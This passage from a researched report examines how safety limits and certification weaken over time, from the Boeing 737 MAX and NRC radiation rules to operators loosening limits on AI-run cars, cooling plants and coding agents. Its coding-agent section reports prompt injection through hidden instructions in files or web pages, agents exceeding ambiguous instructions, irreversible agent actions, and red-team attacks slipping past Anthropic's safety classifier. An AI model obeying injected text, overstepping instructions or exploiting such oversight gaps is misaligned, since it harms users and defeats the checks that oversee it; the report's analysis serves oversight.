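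Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much, and dropped one of the two signals. A single faulty sensor measuring the wing's angle to the air could now set off MCAS, which could act again after the pilots had corrected it. Barkett and colleagues note that each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. The inspector general found that Boeing didn't submit certification documents detailing the increase to the FAA. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the increase, but key certification engineers did not and were relying on a safety case for software that Boeing had since changed.

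MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. In its September 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

One assumption was the time pilots needed to react, which federal guidance allowed companies to set at about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't give the test result to the FAA. Pilot reaction time had the same role in the safety analysis as ρ has in the formula for following distances between cars.

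The committee also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX. Had Boeing described MCAS as more hazardous, that training would have been harder to avoid. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 per cent reported feeling undue pressure. The pressure also reached the FAA itself, where the committee found that managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

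### The reform law and what Boeing has regained

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over which employees a company may appoint to do delegated work, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with that work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act on the controls without a pilot's command. The act also bars the FAA from delegating certain safety findings until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them, so the FAA would have had to examine the four-second figure itself.

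Congress also required an outside panel to study how well delegation was working. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification staff had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against those employees.

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. These certificates are the final check that each new aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly. They are separate from approval of the design, which is where the MCAS assessment went wrong. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authority for three years from June, and from 29 September it let Boeing issue certificates for both models again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors so the agency could compare the results.

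### Why regulators delegate

After the crashes, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Expertise is also a difficulty, because the people who understand a new flight-control system best are usually the ones who built it, and their knowledge would start to go out of date if the regulator hired them. US passenger airlines also had very few fatal accidents in the 2010s, when manufacturers were doing much of their own certification.

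The German data support delegation in one respect, since the banks' approved models ranked borrowers well. Arnal and Lannoo add that internal models, unlike standard weights, give banks a reason to build sound systems for measuring risk. A regulator that ignored this expertise would probably set limits that were too loose for some loans and too strict for others.

The same would be true of an electricity grid, whose operator knows which transformers are old and how customers responded to the last price change. A regulator could use that knowledge to identify dangerous situations without accepting the operator's estimate of how often they happen. It could also change who employs or pays the checkers, an idea researchers have tested in a field experiment with auditors.

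### What a machine-checked proof would change

A machine-checked proof makes some of these failures much easier to catch. If an operator publishes the certificate along with the model and specification, a regulator, an insurer or a competitor can rerun the checker and get the same answer. Nobody could do that with Boeing's safety assessment, which relied on engineers' judgement, and the European Central Bank needed five years to review its banks' models. Who runs the verifier therefore matters much less than who ran the certification at Boeing did.

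A proof tied to the exact software would also have exposed the change to MCAS, because a proof for a system that can move the tail by 0.6 degrees doesn't cover one that can move it by 2.5 degrees. If JPMorgan had formally specified what its spreadsheet should calculate, a checker could have found the division error.

But someone can check the four-second reaction time only by measuring how fast pilots respond, not by rerunning a proof. Boeing had that measurement and would have lost money by reporting it.

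The German study was possible because the central bank already collected loan records from every bank. A single bank with 200 loans in the group rated safest would expect, by its own estimates, about one default every eight years. At the actual rate, it would see about one a year. It would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no defaults in a given year, so one good year would be weak evidence that its estimates were right. The central bank's register had nearly 60,000 yearly records in that group. The banks' estimates implied about 36 defaults among them, and the actual rate implies about 315.

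Grid regulators could get the same advantage for ordinary forecasting errors by collecting meter readings from many operators. They would find it much harder to check an assumption about rare events, such as how often one storm brings down two lines. Even pooled records might contain only a few cases, and the operators would hold most of the evidence about why each line fell.

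## How do the rules themselves weaken over time?

An operator that never edits its specification can still end up with a weaker guarantee. Many of the tolerances in a specification would come from law, and legal rules can gradually weaken. This regulatory drift happens when legislatures or regulators amend a rule, grant exemptions, delay it, stop enforcing it or fail to update it. The exemptions from the output floor for banks are one example. If a specification took its limits from a drifting rule, the guarantee would weaken too, even though every certificate would remain valid.

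### The forms of drift

Suppose the law sets the 0.1 per cent cap on overloads for the hypothetical power line. A regulator could raise the cap to 1 per cent, exempt lines that serve data centres, or postpone it from 2027 to 2030. Anyone who reads the official journal could see all three changes.

Cuts to enforcement are harder to see because the text of the rule stays the same. On the earlier figures, running the line at a 5 per cent cap instead of 0.1 per cent earns the operator an extra £3.5 million a year, or about £1 million after its own losses from failures. If an inspector checks the line every year and fines any breach £4 million, the operator loses money by breaking the rule. If budget cuts reduce the checks to one year in five, the expected fine falls to £800,000 a year, which is less than the operator gains from the breach.

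A rule can also weaken without anyone changing it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this "policy drift" in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. He argued that social programmes had come to cover less of the risk people faced, because the risks had changed and the programmes hadn't. Sometimes this was deliberate, since opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a programme could still block updates to it.

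A safety limit can weaken in the same way. The 0.1 per cent cap allowed about three overload hours a year when the line was full for 3,000 hours. If a successful AI keeps the line full for 6,000 hours, the same cap allows six. If the regulator then approves the controller for a hundred such lines, the cap allows 600 across all of them. The regulator would have to tighten the cap just to keep the public as safe as before.

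### Why later governments loosen rules

A legislature usually can't bind its successors. The lawmakers who agreed on a policy lose power, and the next group wants something different from the same agency. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called this "coalitional drift" in 1992. Making the agency more independent reduces the problem but also gives its officials more freedom to pursue their own aims.

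Lobbying often favours loosening. The looser cap on the invented line costs society £5.9 million a year, or about £3 for each of two million customers. With £1 million a year at stake, the operator can afford a lobbyist, while few customers would spend an afternoon reading a consultation to save £3. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose.

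But a government may also loosen a rule because it was too strict. People blame regulators for accidents but rarely for power stations that never get built, so regulators have their own reasons for caution. Established firms may also welcome strict rules that keep out newcomers. On the earlier figures, the best cap for society was about 0.7 per cent, so a regulator that raised it from 0.1 to 0.7 would be correcting a mistake. Pressure can also make rules stricter, as it did when Congress tightened aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes.

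### US radiation rules

US nuclear regulation has had numerical limits for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors and other civilian uses of radioactive material, limits the dose from a licensed facility to 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public. Licensees must also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already under the limits. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, so even a tiny dose carries some risk.

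In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), that aimed to quadruple US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and named AI among the industries it could power. He argued that the NRC had protected Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the cost, and that other energy sources carry risks too, such as pollution. He called the no-threshold model scientifically unsound and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The NRC also had to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, cut its overall staff, and shrink its committee of safety advisers to the legal minimum. It had to finish rewriting its rules by 23 November 2026.

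The order relied partly on the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman and one of the law's original sponsors, objected to how the administration was changing the rules and opposed any effort "to weaken standards in the name of speed", as E&E News reported in *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). Her objection illustrates Shepsle's point, because lawmakers who vote for a law to promote efficiency can't control how a later administration uses it.

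The Department of Energy acted before the NRC. According to the American Institute of Physics, it removed ALARA from its regulations, which cover its own reactors and those that companies build under its Reactor Pilot Program. The NRC published its proposal in July 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described it as potentially the biggest revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991.

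The NRC largely disagreed with the order on the science. It found no suitable replacement for the no-threshold model, and cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. It also kept both annual limits, although Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) had argued that the current system was probably too cautious. The main changes are to how doses below the limits are handled and who may exceed the limits.

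| | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit for a worker | 5 rem | 5 rem |
| Planned doses above that limit | Up to 10 rem in a year, in exceptional circumstances and with a lifetime cap on the extra dose | Also up to 10 rem in a year if the five-year total stays within 25 rem |
| Annual limit for the public | 100 millirem | 100 millirem |
| Higher public limit on request | Up to 500 millirem | No fixed maximum, but the NRC must approve each case |
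| Constraint on public dose from emissions | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year, or more if reducing it would cost too much |
| Duty below the limits | ALARA | Set precautions at set doses, with cost-benefit tests |

The cost-benefit test partly turns ALARA into a price, much as PJM's penalty factor did for line limits. Under the NRC's planned guidance, $5,200 would be a reasonable amount to spend to avoid one person-rem, which is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. A $100,000 shield that spared a maintenance crew 10 person-rem would cost $10,000 per person-rem, so the licensee could leave it out as long as doses stayed within the limits. The $5,200 is in 2014 dollars, so a licensee that never adjusted it for inflation would buy less protection each year, which is the kind of drift Hacker described.

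### Were the rules too strict?

The NRC argues for the change on the grounds that ALARA no longer has a point at which licensees can stop reducing doses. Licensees differ widely in what they will pay to avoid a dose, and they generally pay well over the NRC's figure. The agency calculates that 70 years at the new emissions constraint would give a person about a 0.09 per cent chance of a fatal cancer from that exposure, up from 0.04 per cent at the old constraint. The baseline chance of dying of cancer is 20 per cent. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the agency was raising the standard for clarity without lowering the standard for safety.

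Critics reply that the NRC kept the science but dropped the protection that follows from it, an argument the Union of Concerned Scientists makes in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*. The Environmental Protection Network, in *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026), told the agency to quantify the added benefit and assess the cumulative consequences before changing a system that affects much more than new reactors. The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. That is very little for an industry the government wants to quadruple in size, though the NRC says it couldn't quantify all the benefits.

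The timing suggests that demand for electricity played a part. In *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model. It said then that ALARA required only reasonable measures, and in its 2026 proposal it accepts that the rule still means this. The NRC reports no new scientific consensus in the proposal, but argues that a declared energy emergency and competition in AI and other energy-intensive technologies "demand urgent action". In *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, McDermott (2026) also links the planned expansion to surging demand from data centres.

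The cost of keeping the rule rose and the president ordered a review, while the NRC's view of the risk hardly changed. That fits the economic worry about successful AI, although here the pressure came from AI's demand for electricity rather than from an operator of an AI controller. The NRC's evidence of overspending still matters, because a higher shadow price can lead a government to correct an old mistake as well as to accept a new risk, and a single proposal may do both.

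### How well did the numbers hold?

The two annual limits remained in place after an order criticized the model behind them, but the NRC proposed to delete ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. This is some evidence that an explicit number is harder to loosen than a duty that depends on judgement. However, the exceptions around the limits grew, and the NRC proposed to raise a lesser number, the emissions constraint, to two and a half times its current value.

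The surviving limits also cost the industry little. According to the NRC, workers rarely receive even a small fraction of their annual limit. An Environmental Protection Agency study of air emissions from 412 facilities found that most exposed the public to no more than 1 millirem a year. Few companies would earn much from raising limits they never approach. The strict cap on the hypothetical power line costs its operator about £1 million a year in lost profit, so it would be a much harder test of whether a limit can survive economic pressure.

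That could change for the nuclear limits too. The NRC says doses are low because of dose-management efforts that mostly grew out of ALARA. If companies relax those efforts, doses may rise towards the limits, and staying under them will start to cost money. The NRC expects its remaining rules and the industry's habits to prevent this. But under the proposal, a facility whose emissions gave the public less than 25 millirem would no longer have to send the NRC an annual report. It would only have to keep its emissions data for inspectors, which would make a gradual rise harder to notice from outside.

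### Changing who can object, and when

The licensing changes show that a government can change how a regulator applies a standard without changing the standard itself. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or Department of War has tested. The order had called for the NRC to consider only risks those departments hadn't already addressed. Under the final rule, applicants must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements and must identify any differences between the tested reactor and the commercial one, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

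This makes the Department of Energy's looser radiation rules more important, because a demonstration reactor can now be a step towards a commercial licence. A company still can't simply transfer the department's approval. How thoroughly the NRC examines the differences will depend on its staff, who also face shorter deadlines.

Under a second October rule, the NRC aims to finish most contested licensing hearings in about a year, and the simplest in six months. Hearings often used to take several years. They will now start as soon as the NRC accepts that an objection deserves a hearing, instead of after its staff finish their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the safety standards stay the same. But local residents may have to prepare their case before they can read the staff's conclusions,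 which could make it harder to find a mistake in an applicant's model.

The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) describes a separate, larger NRC proposal to revise reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting. Speakers at a meeting covered by AIP expected the NRC to finalize its new rules in November.

### The EU's delayed rules for high-risk AI

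The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage their risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

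The Act sets no figure for acceptable risk or accuracy. It relies on technical standards to detail how companies can comply, and those standards were late. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the duties, because complying without standards or functioning national authorities would cost companies more. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), gives the same reasons.

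Governments caused some of the delay themselves. Hanane Taidi told Euronews (2025) that many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Taidi runs the TIC Council, which represents companies that check products for compliance. Without those authorities, governments couldn't formally appoint the bodies that would assess high-risk AI. Member states later approved the postponement in the Council of the EU. They may have had good practical reasons for missing the deadline, but failing to prepare for a law can weaken it considerably.

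Industry also wanted more than extra time. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, argued that companies couldn't realistically comply without the missing standards and authorities, which is a reason to wait until the standards are ready. It also complained that machinery and medical-device makers faced overlapping requirements, which is a reason to change the duties themselves. It warned that a rushed delay would leave those problems unresolved for years.

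The Commission had proposed that the rules apply once standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never arrived. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Rules for critical infrastructure and other stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 (Society for Computers and Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and rules for AI built into products such as lifts from 2 August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

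Lawmakers moved factory machines out of the main high-risk regime to avoid applying two sets of rules to the same equipment. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. If the Commission does this in full, the move will mostly change which law manufacturers have to follow, but otherwise it will exempt them from whatever requirements are left out.

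The postponement is good evidence that a legislature can move a safety deadline at the last minute, even for critical infrastructure. It provides little evidence about numerical limits, because the Act sets none for these systems. A precise limit might have made it easier for companies to prepare, but people would have had to agree on the number and how to measure compliance, and that kind of work was running late.

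As of December 2026, a company can put an AI safety component into service on a European power grid without meeting the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which have been delayed until December 2027. Electricity and cybersecurity laws still apply. The delay may also have effects after 2027, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private grid operator that installs its controller before the duties begin could therefore run it for years under the looser rules. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

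## Have operators already loosened the limits on AI-run systems?

Companies have been changing the limits on AI-run cars, cooling plants and software tools for years. None of the systems below appears to have had a formal guarantee, so their history gives some evidence of how operators treat limits that cost them money or slow them down, but not of whether a proof would have made them act differently.

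### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) how Uber had removed or weakened three safeguards.

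The Volvo's factory emergency braking system could warn of a collision and brake for pedestrians. It worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to choose between two sets of commands. In simulations of the crash, Volvo's braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

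Uber had also put a delay into its own software. If preventing a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software held off the brakes for one second. Uber said it was worried that false detections of hazards would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver, the employee in the driving seat, could take over, but no alarm sounded. After the second, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the same two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

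At 44 mph, the car covered about 20 metres during the delay. If avoiding a hazard already required harder braking than the limits allowed, it would require even harder braking after the delay. The software could then stop the car in time only if the hazard moved away or turned out to be less serious.

Each of Uber's self-driving test cars used to carry a safety driver and a second employee who labelled unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber removed the second employee and gave both jobs to the driver. It said that a new tablet had made the labelling simpler and that the change let it run more test cars.

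Volvo agreed to have its braking switched off, and Uber made the other two decisions itself. At the time, Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. Its rules required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it never predicted that she would cross. By the time it detected the danger, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. The safety driver's phone had been streaming a television show, and the driver looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard. It gave the driver's distraction as the probable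 cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

The three changes each had a plausible reason, but they all made the car more dependent on the person in the driving seat. Uber had evidence that its drivers could be inattentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the videos. It is uncertain whether a second employee would have prevented this crash, because that person's main job was labelling, but the driver would have found it harder to watch television beside a colleague.

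Uber reversed all three changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25. The technical problems were real, but Uber could have solved them before the crash by spending more time and testing more slowly, which makes this the clearest case of harmful loosening.

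### Tesla's rolling stops

US drivers must come to a complete halt at a stop sign, although many don't. In October 2020, Tesla sent some customers an update to its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software that let their cars roll through certain junctions at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), provided every road into the junction had a stop sign.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. For example, the driver had to have enabled the setting, and the car had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car would stop completely. Tesla gave no reason for introducing the feature.

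Tesla itself approved the rolling-stop feature and let each driver decide whether to use it. It met NHTSA to discuss the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January it decided to disable the feature through a recall of 53,822 cars. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with rolling stops.

The seven conditions resemble a written exception in a safety specification. They were precise enough for a regulator to read and question, and Tesla withdrew the feature ten days after the first meeting. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that outsiders can challenge an explicit specification, although the feature had been on the road for 15 months by then.

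It is still unclear whether the rolling stops were dangerous. If Tesla's cars had made a million of them without a crash, the true crash rate could still plausibly be as high as three in a million, and the filing doesn't include the number of rolling stops. The conditions for a rolling stop also depended on what the car detected, and Uber's car had detected a pedestrian for several seconds without recognising what she was.

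After disabling the feature, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the beta software in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to come to a complete stop.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

For years, Waymo's driverless taxis were known for extreme caution. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how they became less cautious in San Francisco, where passengers and other drivers had noticed them changing lanes in a tunnel, leaving smaller gaps and setting off as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of them.

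Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this "was really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", and that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo made the change through its regular software updates.

Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either, and a human would usually cross the line to get round the truck. Waymo's cars now do the same. This exception seems sensible, since the two rules conflict and waiting behind the truck has its own drawbacks.

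Other incidents are harder to explain that way. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, and Bindley reports that another Waymo changed lanes without signalling. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents, so it is unclear which were mistakes and which came from a deliberately looser limit. The San Bruno officers couldn't issue a ticket because California law didn't yet let police cite a car without a driver, so Waymo was under less pressure than an ordinary driver to obey minor traffic rules.

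By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver, and the company reported 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers have. That is strong evidence that the cars were safer than people overall. But the figure combines the years of cautious driving with the more assertive period, so it can't show whether driving more assertively made the cars more or less safe. Crash rates for each software version would be much more informative.

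Waymo also has an unresolved problem with school buses. US drivers must generally stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around one. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo reported no collisions in that filing (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

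The software fix was apparently incomplete. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo and that the total number of incidents is withheld from the public filing. Most of the first investigation also took place after the fix, so most of the incidents could fall in that period even if the cars had become less likely to pass a bus. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

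Nobody has publicly linked these incidents to the more assertive style. A separate software fault could have caused them, and Waymo has never suggested that it wanted its cars to pass stopped school buses. Without crash rates from before and after the change, or the result of NHTSA's inquiry, it is too early to say whether Waymo loosened its limits too far.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's use of AI to cool its data centres is closer to the industrial control that formal guarantees are meant for. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that an AI system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. At that stage the AI recommended changes, and data centre staff decided whether to make them.

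DeepMind announced in August 2018 that the AI now controlled the cooling directly, and said staff had found its recommendations too much work to carry out by hand. Every five minutes, the AI predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and chose the best one that met a set of safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence. A local control system then checked the remaining instructions against limits set by the staff, who could take back control at any time and return the plant to its ordinary rules. The design had something like a gatekeeper and a backup controller, but no formal proof.

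The engineers said they had deliberately kept the AI within narrow bounds, accepting smaller savings for safety and reliability, and would widen the bounds as the technology matured. Savings rose from about 12 to about 30 per cent over the first months of direct control. DeepMind attributed the rise to the AI learning from more data. Similarly, better forecasts let the AI on the invented power line plan for higher flows without a looser cap.

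*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported smaller savings, of about 9 and 13 per cent, from a related system at two commercial sites. These sites had different equipment and starting points, so the lower figures do not mean that Google's AI had become less effective.

Google appears to have been justified in letting the AI act without a person approving each step, since it kept other checks in place and reported no harm. It also had an incentive to avoid mistakes. If servers overheat, Google loses equipment and service, so it bears a much larger share of the harm than a grid operator bears in a blackout. But there appears to be no public account of whether Google later widened the bounds as planned, how far, or on what evidence.

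### Approval habits with coding agents

The largest body of data comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could switch off these requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among experienced users the share was more than 40 per cent, a level reached after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder. The experienced users may have been more willing to take risks from the start, but the rise was gradual, which suggests that many people changed their habits over time.

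Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had argued two months earlier that the AI industry was showing the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his main argument. Language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker hides new instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Yet companies increasingly let model output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax their guard or drop human oversight and, in Rehberger's words, "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

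Anthropic's figures fit this account, but users may instead have been learning, correctly, that the agent needed less help. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

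A person can interrupt an agent that is taking the wrong approach, but can't always undo a command that has already run. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, though some of these may have been simulations.

The other defence of these users is that approving every step doesn't work well anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving. Gomes and McPeak make the same argument for the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Both companies sell agents that are worth more to customers when they run without interruption, but an independent survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), also found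 a problem. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents or other worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because people who use agents heavily also hear about more incidents.

### Learning or losing attention?

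If users are learning where to trust an agent, they should check routine commands less closely but still catch dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

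Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The decline looks much more like fading attention than well-placed trust. Developers might have been more careful with their own projects, where they had something to lose.

People also seem to take more care over a plan than over each command needed to carry it out. In ordinary use, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, but also to time pressure. They warn that repeated approval may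 reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

Anthropic responded by changing the default. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Users and administrators can choose a different setting. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 of the commands it missed, so using both checks would have been barely better than using the classifier alone, and 110 commands would have got past both.

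Auto mode is looser than the original rule that a person should approve every action, but it may be stricter than what people were already doing. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks, and nearly half of the users of its command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends them so that the commands still go through the classifier.

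An operator could misuse the same reasoning. NASA's managers also adjusted a standard to match what was already happening. Anthropic's case is stronger because the company planted known dangers and compared how many each check caught, rather than relying on the lack of accidents.

But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the result. Among its business customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and about 7 per cent still got through after Anthropic improved it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes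 to live systems themselves.

Rehberger's criticism seems right about many of the people who approve commands by habit or switch off the checks. It is less convincing when a company replaces an ineffective check with a better one and measures the difference. But it would apply to Anthropic if the company later relaxed the classifier because few users had complained.

### Sorting the cases

| Change | Who approved it | Judgement |
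|---|---|---|
| Uber weakens emergency braking and removes the second employee | Uber, with Volvo's agreement on the factory braking | Harmful |
| Tesla allows rolling stops | Tesla, then each driver | Undecided: no known crashes, but no count of rolling stops |
| Waymo drives more assertively | Waymo | Undecided: good overall record, but no comparison of before and after |
| Google lets AI control cooling directly | Google | Apparently justified, though the planned wider bounds remain undecided |
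| Coding-agent users stop approving actions, with no other check | Individual users | Undecided: most actions are low-risk, but people lose a chance to stop the dangerous ones |
| Anthropic replaces manual approval with a classifier by default | Anthropic | Apparently justified for ordinary work |

There is no sign that an outside body approved any of these changes beforehand. Regulators intervened in the three car cases only after the cars were on public roads, and in Uber's case only after someone had died. The companies' stated reasons were mostly convenience, fewer false alarms or the ability to run more vehicles. The economic argument predicts these pressures, but they also led to the two changes that appear justified.

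These cases aren't enough to tell how often operators loosen a limit or how often doing so ends badly. A fatal crash leads to a public investigation, and a US carmaker that recalls a defective system must file a report, but a company that considers widening a limit and decides against it usually has nothing to file. Uber showed some restraint in November 2017 when it stopped carrying passengers in its test cars, though it said it did so to concentrate on development. The NTSB mentions this only as background to the crash. Successful loosening can also go unreported, since a plant manager who safely raises a temperature limit by one degree is unlikely to announce it.

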